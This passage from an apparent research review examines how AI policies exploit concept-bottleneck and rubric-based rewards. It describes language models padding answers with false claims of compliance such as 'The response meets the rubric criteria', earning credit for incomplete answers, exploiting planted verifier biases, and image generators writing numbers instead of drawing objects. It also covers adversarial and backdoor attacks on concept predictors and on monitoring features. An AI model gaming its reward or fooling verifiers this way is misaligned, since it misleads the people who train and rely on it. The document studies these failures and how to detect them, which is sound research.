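The two attack columns use different scales. The erasure attack targeted the concepts the model had found in an image one at a time, and its column gives the percentage that disappeared. The introduction attack targeted all the absent concepts at once, and its column gives the number of false concepts added as a percentage of the number originally found. If a model had found 30 of the 112 attributes in a photograph, 33% would mean about ten false ones out of a possible 82. On the undefended models, the introduction attack left at least 92% of the original concepts in place while adding false ones.

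The digit models did worse. Each digit has only two or three of the 12 concepts, one for its identity and one or two for whether it contains straight or curved lines. In the jointly trained model, the introduction attack added 114% as many false concepts as the model had originally found, while the predicted digit stayed the same. In the sequentially trained model, it added 71% as many.

On the birds, these failures were rare unless the attack targeted the concepts. When Sinha and colleagues ran a standard attack that left the concept scores out of its objective, it erased 1% of the joint model's bird concepts and introduced 8%. On the digits, it erased 4% and introduced 53%, which was less than half of what the targeted attack introduced. The difference matters because a concept-bottleneck reward puts the concept scores into the training objective.

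However, if the budget of 0.2 for the birds is on the 0-to-1 scale that the paper uses for its constraint, a pixel could change by a fifth of its full range. That is 20 times the change in the simple example above and may well be visible. Doubling the budget let the erasure attack succeed on 99% of concepts in the joint model, but Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the images start to look altered at larger budgets.

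### Joint training and the defence

In joint training, the concept predictors and the final stage learn together, so errors in predicting the bird's species also adjust the concept predictors. In sequential training, the concept predictors learn from concept labels alone and then stay fixed. Sinha and colleagues expected joint training to be more vulnerable to attack because the predictors can learn features that correlate with a species but are unrelated to the named concept. An attacker can then change those features without changing the ones that show the concept.

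This explanation is plausible but untested. The joint model's concept predictors were also wrong almost twice as often on unaltered bird images, so many of their scores may have been closer to the threshold. The ranking also differed on the x-rays, where the confounding attack moved concept values by an average of 1.06 in the sequential model and 0.57 in the joint one. If the pattern on birds holds for rewards, it favours systems such as Go and colleagues' compositional preference model, whose predictors do not change when the weights are fitted to preferences.

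The hybrid method combines joint and sequential training. Only the concept predictors learn for the first half of training, then the whole model trains together at a lower learning rate. By itself, this method gave results between those of joint and sequential training. Most of the protection came from robust concept learning, a defence that Sinha and colleagues added.

The defence is a form of adversarial training. For each training image, an inner loop looks for a small change that makes the concept predictors as wrong as possible. An outer loop then updates the model to give the correct concepts for both the original and the altered image. Sinha and colleagues reason that a normal dataset has gaps where predictors can behave unpredictably. For example, it may contain many birds with black wings, but not in every size, shape and pose. The altered images fill some of the gaps around each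 photograph.

The defence worked almost completely against erasure on the x-rays, where the success rate fell from 62% for the joint model to 1% for the defended hybrid, even at twice the original pixel budget. On the birds, it fell from 66% to 23%, but was 36% at the largest budget. The evidence on introduction is less clear because the paper gives conflicting figures for the defended hybrid at the same budget. The main results give 23%, which is worse than the defended joint model, and the appendix gives 7%. Both are lower than the 33% for ordinary joint training, but they imply very different amounts of added protection from the hybrid.

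The table also shows that the defence raised the error on bird species from 19% to 28% and made the concept predictors less accurate on ordinary photographs. A reward built on these predictors would be harder to attack but would make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. On the x-rays, the concept values became slightly more accurate, but the error in the severity grade rose from 0.38 to 0.45.

### Does a bottleneck make a model more robust?

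*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study by Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, which found that bottleneck models kept more of their accuracy than ordinary networks under weak to moderate attacks, especially when trained sequentially. Rasheed and colleagues attributed this to the bottleneck removing variation that is not essential to the task. Zhang and colleagues argue that this finding does not really contradict that of Sinha and colleagues. Rasheed and colleagues measured whether the final label survived an attack, whereas Sinha and colleagues held the label fixed and measured whether the concepts survived. Both findings can be true of one model, since many sets of concept scores lead to the same species.

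Zhang and colleagues also suspected that the answer depended on how the image changed. To test this, they used an image generator that draws a bird from a list of numbers called a latent code. Partway through, the generator converts the latent code into a concept code of 15 named concepts, which the researchers could edit before it finished the picture. Editing the concept code changes properties that people can name, while editing the latent code changes the image smoothly without targeting any named property. They showed the resulting pictures to an ordinary classifier and a bottleneck model built on the same pretrained network, using only birds that both models had originally labelled the same way.

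When an attacker with the larger budget searched for the most damaging change to the latent code, the bottleneck model kept its label in 23.5% of cases and the ordinary classifier in 8%. With the smaller budget, the figures were 37.5% and 29.5%. The ordinary classifier did better against attacks on the concept code. With the smaller budget, it kept its label in 72% of cases, compared with 60.5% for the bottleneck model. With the larger budget, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck shifts a model's sensitivity from one kind of change to another.

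Part of that second result may be correct behaviour rather than a weakness. The attack alters the concept code that the generator uses, so the generated bird is somewhat different. If its wing has changed colour, the predictor is right to register the new colour, and the label may change for a good reason. A reward should respond in the same way when a policy adds a real concept to its output.

On the bird dataset, the bottleneck was no more robust to random changes than the ordinary classifier. Five random concept flips changed its label in 80.1% of cases, compared with 77.7% for the ordinary classifier. Of nine differences, only this one remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On an easier dataset of ten everyday categories, noise in the latent code almost never changed either model's label.

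Zhang and colleagues then made the easier dataset harder by adding ten similar categories. Under moderate noise, the bottleneck's label changed less often than the ordinary classifier's (6.1% against 8.0%), and they suggest that bottlenecks are most useful where categories resemble each other. But in their check with another network, DenseNet-161, the bottleneck's label changed more often, in about 10% of cases against 6.7% for the ordinary classifier. Adding concepts did not reliably make the bottleneck more stable. With ten concepts flipped, it was marginally more stable than the ordinary classifier when the list had 27 concepts and slightly less stable when it had 36.

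They also tried randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The method can guarantee that no change up to a certain size will alter that answer. On the birds, the guarantee against concept flips was nearly useless for both models, covering an average of less than 0.01 flips. Smoothing was more useful as a defence, raising the bottleneck's survival rate under the stronger latent attack from 23.5% to 33.5%. Smoothing over concept flips raised survival under the stronger concept attack from 41% to 55.5%, but lowered the share of correct labels on unaltered birds from 100% to 82.5%.

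The distinction between a stable label and stable concepts mostly disappears when the output is a reward. A classifier picks the species with the highest score, so a few wrong concepts often leave its answer unchanged. But when the reward is a weighted sum of concept scores, changing any score with nonzero weight changes the reward. Sinha and colleagues' measurements of the concepts are therefore more relevant to a concept-bottleneck reward than Rasheed and colleagues' measurements of the label. Inputs that fool the concept predictor also no longer need to keep the final output fixed, because a policy gains by changing it.

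### Tampering with the concepts themselves

An attacker with access to the model's internals could alter the concept scores directly, without changing the image. In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026), an independent researcher, calculates the smallest change to the scores that would make the final stage choose a different species. With 15 bird species and 312 attributes, the average change needed was 0.46, less than turning one attribute fully on or off. As a defence, Sridhar added a training term that rewards the model for making the required change larger.

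According to the abstract, this raised the distance from 0.46 to over 4,200 and kept accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline. The paper's results table does not show both results at the same setting. When accuracy fell by only 2 points, from 72.2% to 70.2%, the distance was 14.3. The distance passed 4,200 only when accuracy had dropped to 61.6%.

These distances are also worryingly large. Each of the 312 scores lies between 0 and 1, so no two sets of scores can be more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. At a distance of 4,200, no possible set of scores would change the label. Even a distance of 14.3 would require altering at least 205 of the 312 scores. Such a model resists tampering because it barely responds to its concepts. A person who corrected a mistaken concept would get no response either, since a correction overwrites a score just as an attack does. An aggregator hardened like this would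 be useless as a reward, because real concepts would add almost nothing to it.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tampered with prototype networks, a different type of interpretable model. These classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples, and the matches serve as the explanation. For instance, a bird may be labeled a cardinal because its wing resembles a stored cardinal wing. Baniecki and Biecek replaced the stored bird parts in trained bird-recognition networks with pieces of car photographs, then retrained the final stage. The best network still identified 85.7% of birds correctly, compared with 87.2% before. Another altered network, about 84% accurate, matched a bird's eye to a headlight. Accuracy therefore gave little sign that the explanations had become meaningless.

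In a second experiment, they planted a backdoor in networks that diagnose skin lesions, so that a small patch in a corner of the image switched the diagnosis. In the most successful case, the patch worked 91% of the time, accuracy on images without the patch barely changed, and the explanation stayed close to the original image's. Baniecki and Biecek argue, but did not test, that concept bottleneck models would resist both attacks better because their concepts come from labelled data and people can compare the named concepts with the image. The introduction attacks above show that an image can also mislead a predictor trained on labelled concepts, even if no one has tampered with its training.

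### Features inside a language model

All of these experiments used images, where an attacker can change thousands of values by tiny amounts. Text can't be changed as finely, because the smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token (a word or part of one). Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether concepts in a language model are still easy to manipulate under that restriction. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a language model's internal activations using a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers then try to match these features with concepts.

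Li and colleagues tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models on texts that were mostly 5 to 30 tokens long. They changed one token or added one at the end, using gradients to find promising candidates. Sometimes they tried to switch a single feature on or off, and sometimes to make the whole set of active features resemble that of an unrelated text. In one example, replacing one token doubled the overlap between two texts' features. Across their models and datasets, these changes could manipulate the features in most scenarios without much effect on the language model's own activations. They conclude that the features may be unsuitable for monitoring a model unless researchers first find a way to clean them up.

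Li and colleagues' method assumes that changing one token changes the meaning only slightly. That is often true, but adding a word like "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and replacing one token in a ten-token text changes a tenth of it. Some of the changes in the features may therefore have been correct. The underlying activations were stable, which suggests that much of the fragility came from the autoencoder, which turns small differences into features that are either active or inactive. The probe that Prasad and colleagues used as a reward reads activations directly, so Li and colleagues' result does not show that the probe has the same weakness. It does show that changing one token can be enough to make a tool that reads activations give a misleading result.

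### From an attacker to a policy

These attackers computed the predictors' gradients, whereas a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning receives only a reward for each output, and training makes the higher-reward outputs more likely. In the simple example with 150,000 pixels, random changes would shift the policy's score by about 0.004 at a time. The policy could still improve, because training can build on small gains over many steps, but it would need far more attempts. A training method that passed the predictors' gradients back into the policy would remove this protection.

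Language models face a further obstacle, because a policy can only receive reward for text that it writes, whereas Li and colleagues could try any token in the vocabulary. If the starting policy would write an odd token in one response in ten million, the token would probably never appear in a run of 320,000 responses like Gunjal and colleagues', and training could not reinforce it. Yes-or-no criteria make this obstacle larger, because a change that raises a concept score from 0.2 to 0.4 earns some reward if the reward is continuous but none with a threshold of 0.5.

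The attackers also crafted a separate input for each image. A policy uses the same weights for all its prompts, so training favours tricks that work across many of them. Training is therefore more likely to produce a confident closing sentence than a pattern of pixels that fools a predictor about one photograph but not the next.

In other respects the policy has more freedom than Sinha and colleagues' attacks, which had to stay within a fixed distance of an existing photograph. A policy starts from a prompt and may change its whole output, including its structure, tone or composition, within whatever limit the KL penalty sets on its overall behaviour. It can even put misleading text inside an image. The reward doesn't require these changes to be invisible, so a person who looks at the output may be able to spot them.

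This freedom weakens the case for using the defence unchanged. Robust concept learning trains predictors to withstand small changes to real images, and its success on x-rays shows that it can do this well. An answer written in a new style may differ from the training data much more than a slightly altered image does. Training a reward model on outputs that a policy has found to exploit it would cover more of these unfamiliar answers.

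Among the attacks on concepts, only introduction corresponds to spoofing, because it makes a predictor detect a concept that is absent. Its success rate of 30% to 33% on undefended bird models is therefore a better guide than the 56% to 66% for erasure, though neither figure estimates how often a policy would succeed. Erasure matters when a concept has a negative weight. A policy could gain from hiding an unsafe instruction from the safety predictor, just as it could from faking a citation.

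Sridhar altered the concept scores directly, but a policy that controls only its output can change them only through the predictors. However, if the reward is computed from the policy's own activations, as Huang and colleagues' is, training could change those activations in ways that raise the reward without improving the text. Prasad and colleagues avoid this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the starting model, so the policy can influence the probe only through the words it writes.

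## How language models learn to pass a checklist without meeting it

Training runs can show which of a predictor's mistakes a policy exploits. For language models, the most detailed evidence comes from rubric rewards, which have the structure of a concept bottleneck under a different name. Each judgment covers one written criterion, so researchers can later use stronger models to check whether the response met it.

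### Two verifiers and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the company Scale AI, ran this check on medical and science questions. Their reward is

R = (Σ₊ wⱼĉⱼ + Σ₋ |wⱼ|(1 − ĉⱼ)) / Σ |wⱼ|

where ĉⱼ is 1 if the verifier judges that criterion j holds and 0 if not. Σ₊ covers the criteria with positive weights and Σ₋ those with negative ones. Every weight in their data was positive, so in practice the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the verifier credited.

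The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It wrote 16 responses to each question without seeing the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained it on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science questions, with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap to run) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and kept all other training settings the same. They ran each of the four combinations only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

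A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the verifiers. The panel regraded the policy's responses to 300 test questions in each field, using the same rubrics and grading instructions as the verifier. Its unanimous judgments gave a reference reward, which was not used in training.

### Credit that the panel rejects

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the verifier credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

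exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight. The panel unanimously accepts four, unanimously rejects four and splits on two. The exploitation rate is 40%, because only the four unanimous rejections count towards it.

| Questions | Verifier | False credit before training, as a share of all criteria | Exploitation rate during training |
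|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the jump from 10.3% to 39% in the first row comes from the change of denominator rather than from training. The 10.3% is the share of false credits among all criteria, including those the verifier correctly marked as unmet. If the untrained policy's responses meet 30 of 100 medical criteria, which is close to the panel's ratings, GPT-4o-mini misses about 7 of those 30 and wrongly credits about 10 of the other 70. It therefore credits 33 criteria, and 10 of those, or about 30%, are wrong before any training. Newly credited criteria are also more doubtful than credited criteria overall, because borderline cases change from "unmet" to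 "met" more easily than clear ones.

The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives about 15%, at the low end of its range in medicine during training, so its exploitation rate may reflect little more than its ordinary leniency. The rise of 26 points in medicine and 12 in science under the weak verifier is stronger evidence that training made exploitation worse.

Even that rise has two possible causes. Either the policy produces more false credit, or it runs out of real improvements, so that false credit makes up a larger share of new gains. Both probably happened. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the reference reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, so the policy did improve at first. The reference reward then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's reward kept rising until the end of the run, or close to it. Because the gap between the two rewards widened, false credit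 must also have grown in absolute terms.

HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics from physicians, gave a similar result with a different grader, GPT-4.1. The medical policy trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25% of its gain, but the scores in their table give about 19%. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 at step 350 and was at 0.316 at step 450.

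Larger policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-verifier medical run with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Both earned higher reference rewards than the 7-billion-parameter model, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

All these figures depend on the panel being right. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgments in each field, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier, scored about the same, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so some of the credit the panel rejected may have been a legitimate difference of opinion. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5. The experts judged responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo,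 so the comparison does not show how reliable the panel is on text from a policy trained to score well with a verifier.

The measured rate of exploitation can depend heavily on the choice of checker. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a model write responses that would score well on a rubric even if they made unsupported claims. They kept 45 rubrics, the responses and the rubric scores fixed, and changed only the setup that decided whether a response was dishonest. The rate was 33.3% with one setup, 66.7% with another and 75.6% with a third. Mahmoud and colleagues required three different models to agree, which makes their rate less dependent on any one checker, but an error common to all three would still affect it.

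### Three ways to fall short

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the verifier marked a criterion as met and the whole panel disagreed. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the verifier's and the panel's explanations and wrote one sentence on why the verifier had failed. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into three types.

In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a compound criterion. For example, a rubric might require a response to say both that a drug can raise blood pressure and that patients should have their pressure checked every month. The response mentions only the first point, but the verifier credits the whole criterion. In a rarer version, the criterion requires a list, such as three symptoms, and the response gives only two.

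In 34.6% of cases, the verifier gave credit for something the response only implied. For example, the criterion might be "States that antibiotics do not work against viruses" and the response "Colds are viral, so rest and drink plenty of fluids." A knowledgeable reader can infer the missing statement, and the verifier marks the criterion as met. This type also includes recommendations that lack a required reason.

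The other 29.4% were loose matches. In some, the verifier accepts a response that is on the right topic but lacks the required claim. For example, a criterion might require an explanation that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure is lower, while the response mentions only that altitude affects cooking. In others, the verifier accepts a related idea in place of the correct one, such as insulin resistance instead of a lack of insulin.

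GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many of these cases as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues think this reflects a basic limitation of checking rubrics rather than the blind spots of one model. That may be right, but the mix could also be similar because both verifiers come from OpenAI, use the same grading instructions and judge responses from the same starting policy. The criteria could also determine the mix, since a rubric with many two-part criteria gives any lenient verifier many chances to overlook the second part.

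The sorting method may also have made the two verifiers look more alike. The prompt limited GPT-5.4 to describing the logical structure of the failure, without the content of the response. If the policy had started adding the same reassuring sentence to every response, GPT-5.4 might still have reported only that the verifier gave credit for something the response didn't state. The stable mix is therefore weak evidence that no new trick appeared.

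### Lenient judgments and empty claims

All of these failures can happen without the policy targeting the verifier. For example, a policy might write 16 responses to the blood-pressure question. Ten don't mention blood pressure, five mention that the drug can raise it, and one also recommends monthly checks. A careful verifier would credit only the last response. A lenient one credits all six that mention blood pressure, so training makes all six more common, though five of them are incomplete. The policy learns to mention blood pressure but gets no extra reward for recommending monthly checks. Its responses improve a little, which fits the early rise in the reference reward, but the verifier's reward overstates the improvement.

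Other training runs have produced text that looks more like deliberate deception. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to follow complicated instructions, using a reward of 1 if the verifier judged that a response met every criterion and 0 otherwise. Early in their experiments, the policy added lines such as "all instructions are followed", and the verifier credited responses with criteria they had not met. Such lines are especially useful to the policy under an all-or-nothing reward, because a response that meets nine criteria out of ten gets a reward of 0 unless the verifier also accepts the tenth. He and colleagues trained a better verifier and added criteria to discourage this behaviour, including one requiring responses to be free of odd artefacts such as lengthy self-evaluation. They report that these changes solved the problem in their experiments.

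Wang, Shi and colleagues (*OPD Before RL*, 2026) measured a much more severe case. They first trained a small Qwen2.5 model to imitate a larger model's answers to science questions, then trained it further using rewards from Qwen3-32B, which scored its answers against a rubric. After 600 steps of this second stage, a search for telltale words and phrases flagged 75.2% of its responses for mentioning the rubric or praising their own correctness, structure or length. When Qwen3-32B regraded the flagged responses under instructions to give no credit for such claims alone, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

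In one example, the task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. The response described a derivation without giving one, and included the statements "The answer is at least 7000 words long" and "The response meets the rubric criteria." It received a perfect score. A second policy, which was trained differently before the rubric training, wrote out formulas for the same task and scored 0.648.

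This closely matches the invented phrasing that fooled ten predictors at once, and in both cases it matters how often the starting policy uses the phrasing. The larger model saw the rubric when it wrote its answers and was told to maximize the score without mentioning the rubric. Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that some of its answers claimed compliance anyway. The small model could then have learned these claims by imitation, and the rubric reward would have made them more common. The second policy wrote its own responses and learned from the probabilities that the larger model assigned to each next word, so it never trained on the larger model's complete answers. The search flagged only 1.7% of its final responses, and regrading lowered its score by 0.005. However, when Wang, Shi and colleagues repeated the imitation method without the instruction to maximize the score, the policy found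 another exploit and wrote outlines of answers that earned credit without the required content.

Lenient judgments and empty claims are both spoofing, and training can produce either without any intention to deceive. They differ in how useful the text is to a reader. A mention of blood pressure is still useful without the advice on monthly checks, but a reader would lose nothing if "The response meets the rubric criteria" were deleted.

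The difference also affects how easily developers can catch the problem. They can search for self-praise or tell the verifier to ignore it, but an answer that omits half of a criterion contains no suspicious phrase. A general claim of compliance may also remain effective under Rubric Dropout, which *RubricArmor* (2026) describes as leaving out random criteria at each step, because the claim can sway the verifier on whichever criteria remain. Such a claim would have no effect on the fixed rules that *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses where possible.

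### Planting a bias in the verifier

In ordinary runs, researchers don't know in advance which biases a verifier has or when a policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL in which they choose the bias themselves. One judge scores each response against the rubric. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature, and the policy receives

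reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Because the testbed records the rubric score separately, researchers can see when the policy starts to chase the bonus.

Wang, Hao and colleagues planted four biases: for particular words, a warm or polite tone, self-praise and a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with each bias on two sets of tasks, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It repeated the word "empower", ended health answers with "feel free" to ask more, added notes praising its own response or divided everything into three parts. It did not learn to exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. They suggest this was because the starting model rarely wrote that way on those tasks.

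Hacking was taken to begin at the first step where the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature had both passed their thresholds. The estimate is the most common starting step across 12 pairs of thresholds, with the earliest and latest steps as a range.

| Tasks | Planted bias | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 75 |
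| HealthBench | Words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 482 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a good response (one with a rubric score above 0.5) has the feature, divided by the same odds for other responses, using responses from the first 60 steps. Hacking generally began later in runs where the ratio was low. Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute this to ordinary training on the rubric making a feature more common if it tends to occur in good responses and less common if it tends to occur in bad ones. Six runs are too few to establish this, and hacking began earlier in two other runs than in the one with the highest ratio.

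Self-praise took the longest to appear, even though Qwen3-4B could produce it on request 95% of the time. It became a dominant habit in *OPD Before RL*, where the policy had probably already learned it from another model's answers. How often a policy already writes an exploit, and in which responses, seems to matter more for discovering it than whether the policy can write it.

The difficulty of producing a feature mattered more after the model had discovered it. In most runs, use of the feature spread quickly once hacking had begun, but it spread much more slowly in the VerInstruct format run. Qwen3-4B could follow the required format only 66% of the time when asked. The share of responses with this format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. A larger bonus did make hacking start earlier. For the word bias on HealthBench, it started at step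 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

Self-praise, the slowest exploit, was also the most harmful. Without a planted bias, training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bias, the score fell to 36.1, while it ended at 43.2 with the tone bias and 44.4 with the word bias. On a separate instruction-following test, training on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias lowered the model's score from 31.7 to 23.7.

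The planted bonus is a simplified stand-in for a verifier's error. In the drug example, the policy gains from a wrong judgment about a particular criterion. In CHERRL, it gains a fixed amount for the feature regardless of the rubric, much as it would if a phrase made the verifier misjudge many criteria at once. The standard bonus of 0.5 is also large, and nobody knows how it compares with the biases of real verifiers. The onset steps can therefore be used to compare biases with each other, but not to predict how soon an ordinary run will go wrong.

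Wang, Hao and colleagues also used these runs to test the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model that looks for reward hacking in training logs. The log gives it each response's step, prompt, rubric and total reward, but no information about the planted bias. RHDA compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, uses short programs to count the suspected feature, and narrows down the step at which the count began to rise sharply.

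RHDA detected hacking in all six runs. Its best version placed the start of hacking within the reference range in four runs and 5 and 6 steps too early in the other two. The same language model with a general coding tool also detected hacking in all six, but its estimates fell outside the ranges by a total of 80 steps, compared with 11 for RHDA. Simpler monitors, which examined three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

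These results probably overstate how well the detector works. The comparison covered only the six runs with hacking, not the two without it, so it gives no false-alarm rate. RHDA was also better at identifying when a change happened than what it was. It labelled the tone bias as padding with commentary and the HealthBench word bias as growing length, although it cited the "feel free" pattern as evidence. Most importantly, every planted bias left a repeated phrase or layout in the text. Wang, Hao and colleagues acknowledge that subtler exploits may require closer comparison of meaning or help from people. The incomplete and loosely matching answers that Mahmoud and colleagues found are of this subtler kind.

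### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Mahmoud and colleagues propose another warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which needs neither a panel nor a suspicious phrase. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't. They gave the policy the rubric along with the question, sampled ten responses, and calculated how probable the same policy would find those responses with and without the rubric:

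Δ = average of [log p(response | question) − log p(response | question, rubric)]

The average is per token, so long responses don't dominate it. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, Δ is about −0.22. A value close to zero means that the policy already writes much the same way without the rubric as it would with it.

This is a useful target because the policy gives far better answers when it is told what to include. The medical policy earned reference rewards of 0.75 to 0.83 with the rubric, both before and throughout training, but never more than 0.38 without it. Δ should therefore move towards zero if the policy learns to cover the required content, but not necessarily if it learns to exploit a lenient verifier.

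In all four main runs, Δ followed the reference reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak verifier, Δ peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak, and then levelled off or fell. The verifier's own reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it didn't show when the reference reward had stopped improving. Δ also worked as a signal for the two larger policies. Response length doesn't seem to explain the changes in Δ, because length grew most in the runs with the weak verifier, where Δ stopped improving.

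The method assumes that the policy responds honestly when it sees the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two weak-verifier runs by having the panel grade those responses, and their quality held up. A policy that had learned to claim compliance might make the same claims with and without the rubric, which would bring Δ closer to zero for the wrong reason. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test Δ on such a policy.

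### Correct judgments, worse answers

Using a better verifier and stopping training at the right time both address false credit, but Mahmoud and colleagues also found that responses can get worse even when the verifier mostly applies the rubric correctly. They compared responses from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier to the original model's on 500 questions. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

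Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's responses did include more of what the rubrics required, so this isn't spoofing. But they lost qualities that the rubrics rarely named or gave little weight. The policy did not come out ahead overall in any run, though a better verifier made the decline smaller. In medicine, GPT-5.4's overall rating fell by 0.95 points with the strong verifier and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65.

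Mahmoud and colleagues trace the decline to what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that responses met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for "avoid" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Average response length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

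Longer responses made more claims, including more false ones. But when Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through training, meeting more of the "contain" criteria had almost no correlation with the *proportion* of claims that were false (−0.008). The policy seems to have made more claims at about the same level of accuracy. The rating scale for factual correctness counts errors, with five or more false claims receiving the lowest score, so a longer answer can score lower without being less accurate per sentence. The instructions also told the judges to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it makes the preference for the original model depend partly on how the researchers defined quality.

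The decline was much smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41 and the judges preferred the original model in 57% of the comparisons with a clear winner. Length is a more likely reason for this than HealthBench's rubrics, which Mahmoud and colleagues point out give more weight to avoiding faults. The policy's HealthBench answers grew to only 3,444 characters. The judges who gave these ratings never saw the rubrics, and the policy had trained on the same rewards in both cases.

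## How image generators learn to trigger detectors

Image generators give the clearest examples of spoofing because anyone can count the turtles in a picture, while it can take a doctor to judge whether a medical answer meets a criterion. Researchers in this area rarely use the term "concept-bottleneck reward", but many of their rewards have the same two stages, with an object detector or an image-reading language model as the concept predictor.

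### Six turtles

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known case. The policy was Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in 50 steps. In each round of training, the policy generated 256 images, and each finished image received a reward. If an image's reward was above the average for its prompt, the update made the steps that produced it more likely.

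LLaVA, a language model that accepts images as input, wrote a short description of each image. The reward measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description covered. A free description is less constrained than a list of concept scores, but the reward still depended on the image only through that description.

When the prompts asked for a specific number of animals, the policy learned to write the number instead of drawing that many animals. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Black and colleagues show this as an example and don't say how often it happened. They left overoptimization to future work, and for their main results they chose by hand the last version of each model before its images deteriorated.

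A typographic attack uses written words to mislead an image model. Goh and colleagues described it in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a study of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Some of CLIP's neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. This is probably because a word inside a captioned image often names what the image shows, so reading the word usually helps CLIP find the right caption. LLaVA receives images through a CLIP encoder, so it probably has the same weakness.

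Writing the number may also be easier to learn than drawing that many objects. To draw six turtles, the generator has to coordinate separate objects across the whole picture, whereas a rough "six" fits in one corner. The spelling did not need to be good, as long as LLaVA's description of the image was closer to the prompt than its descriptions of the other images.

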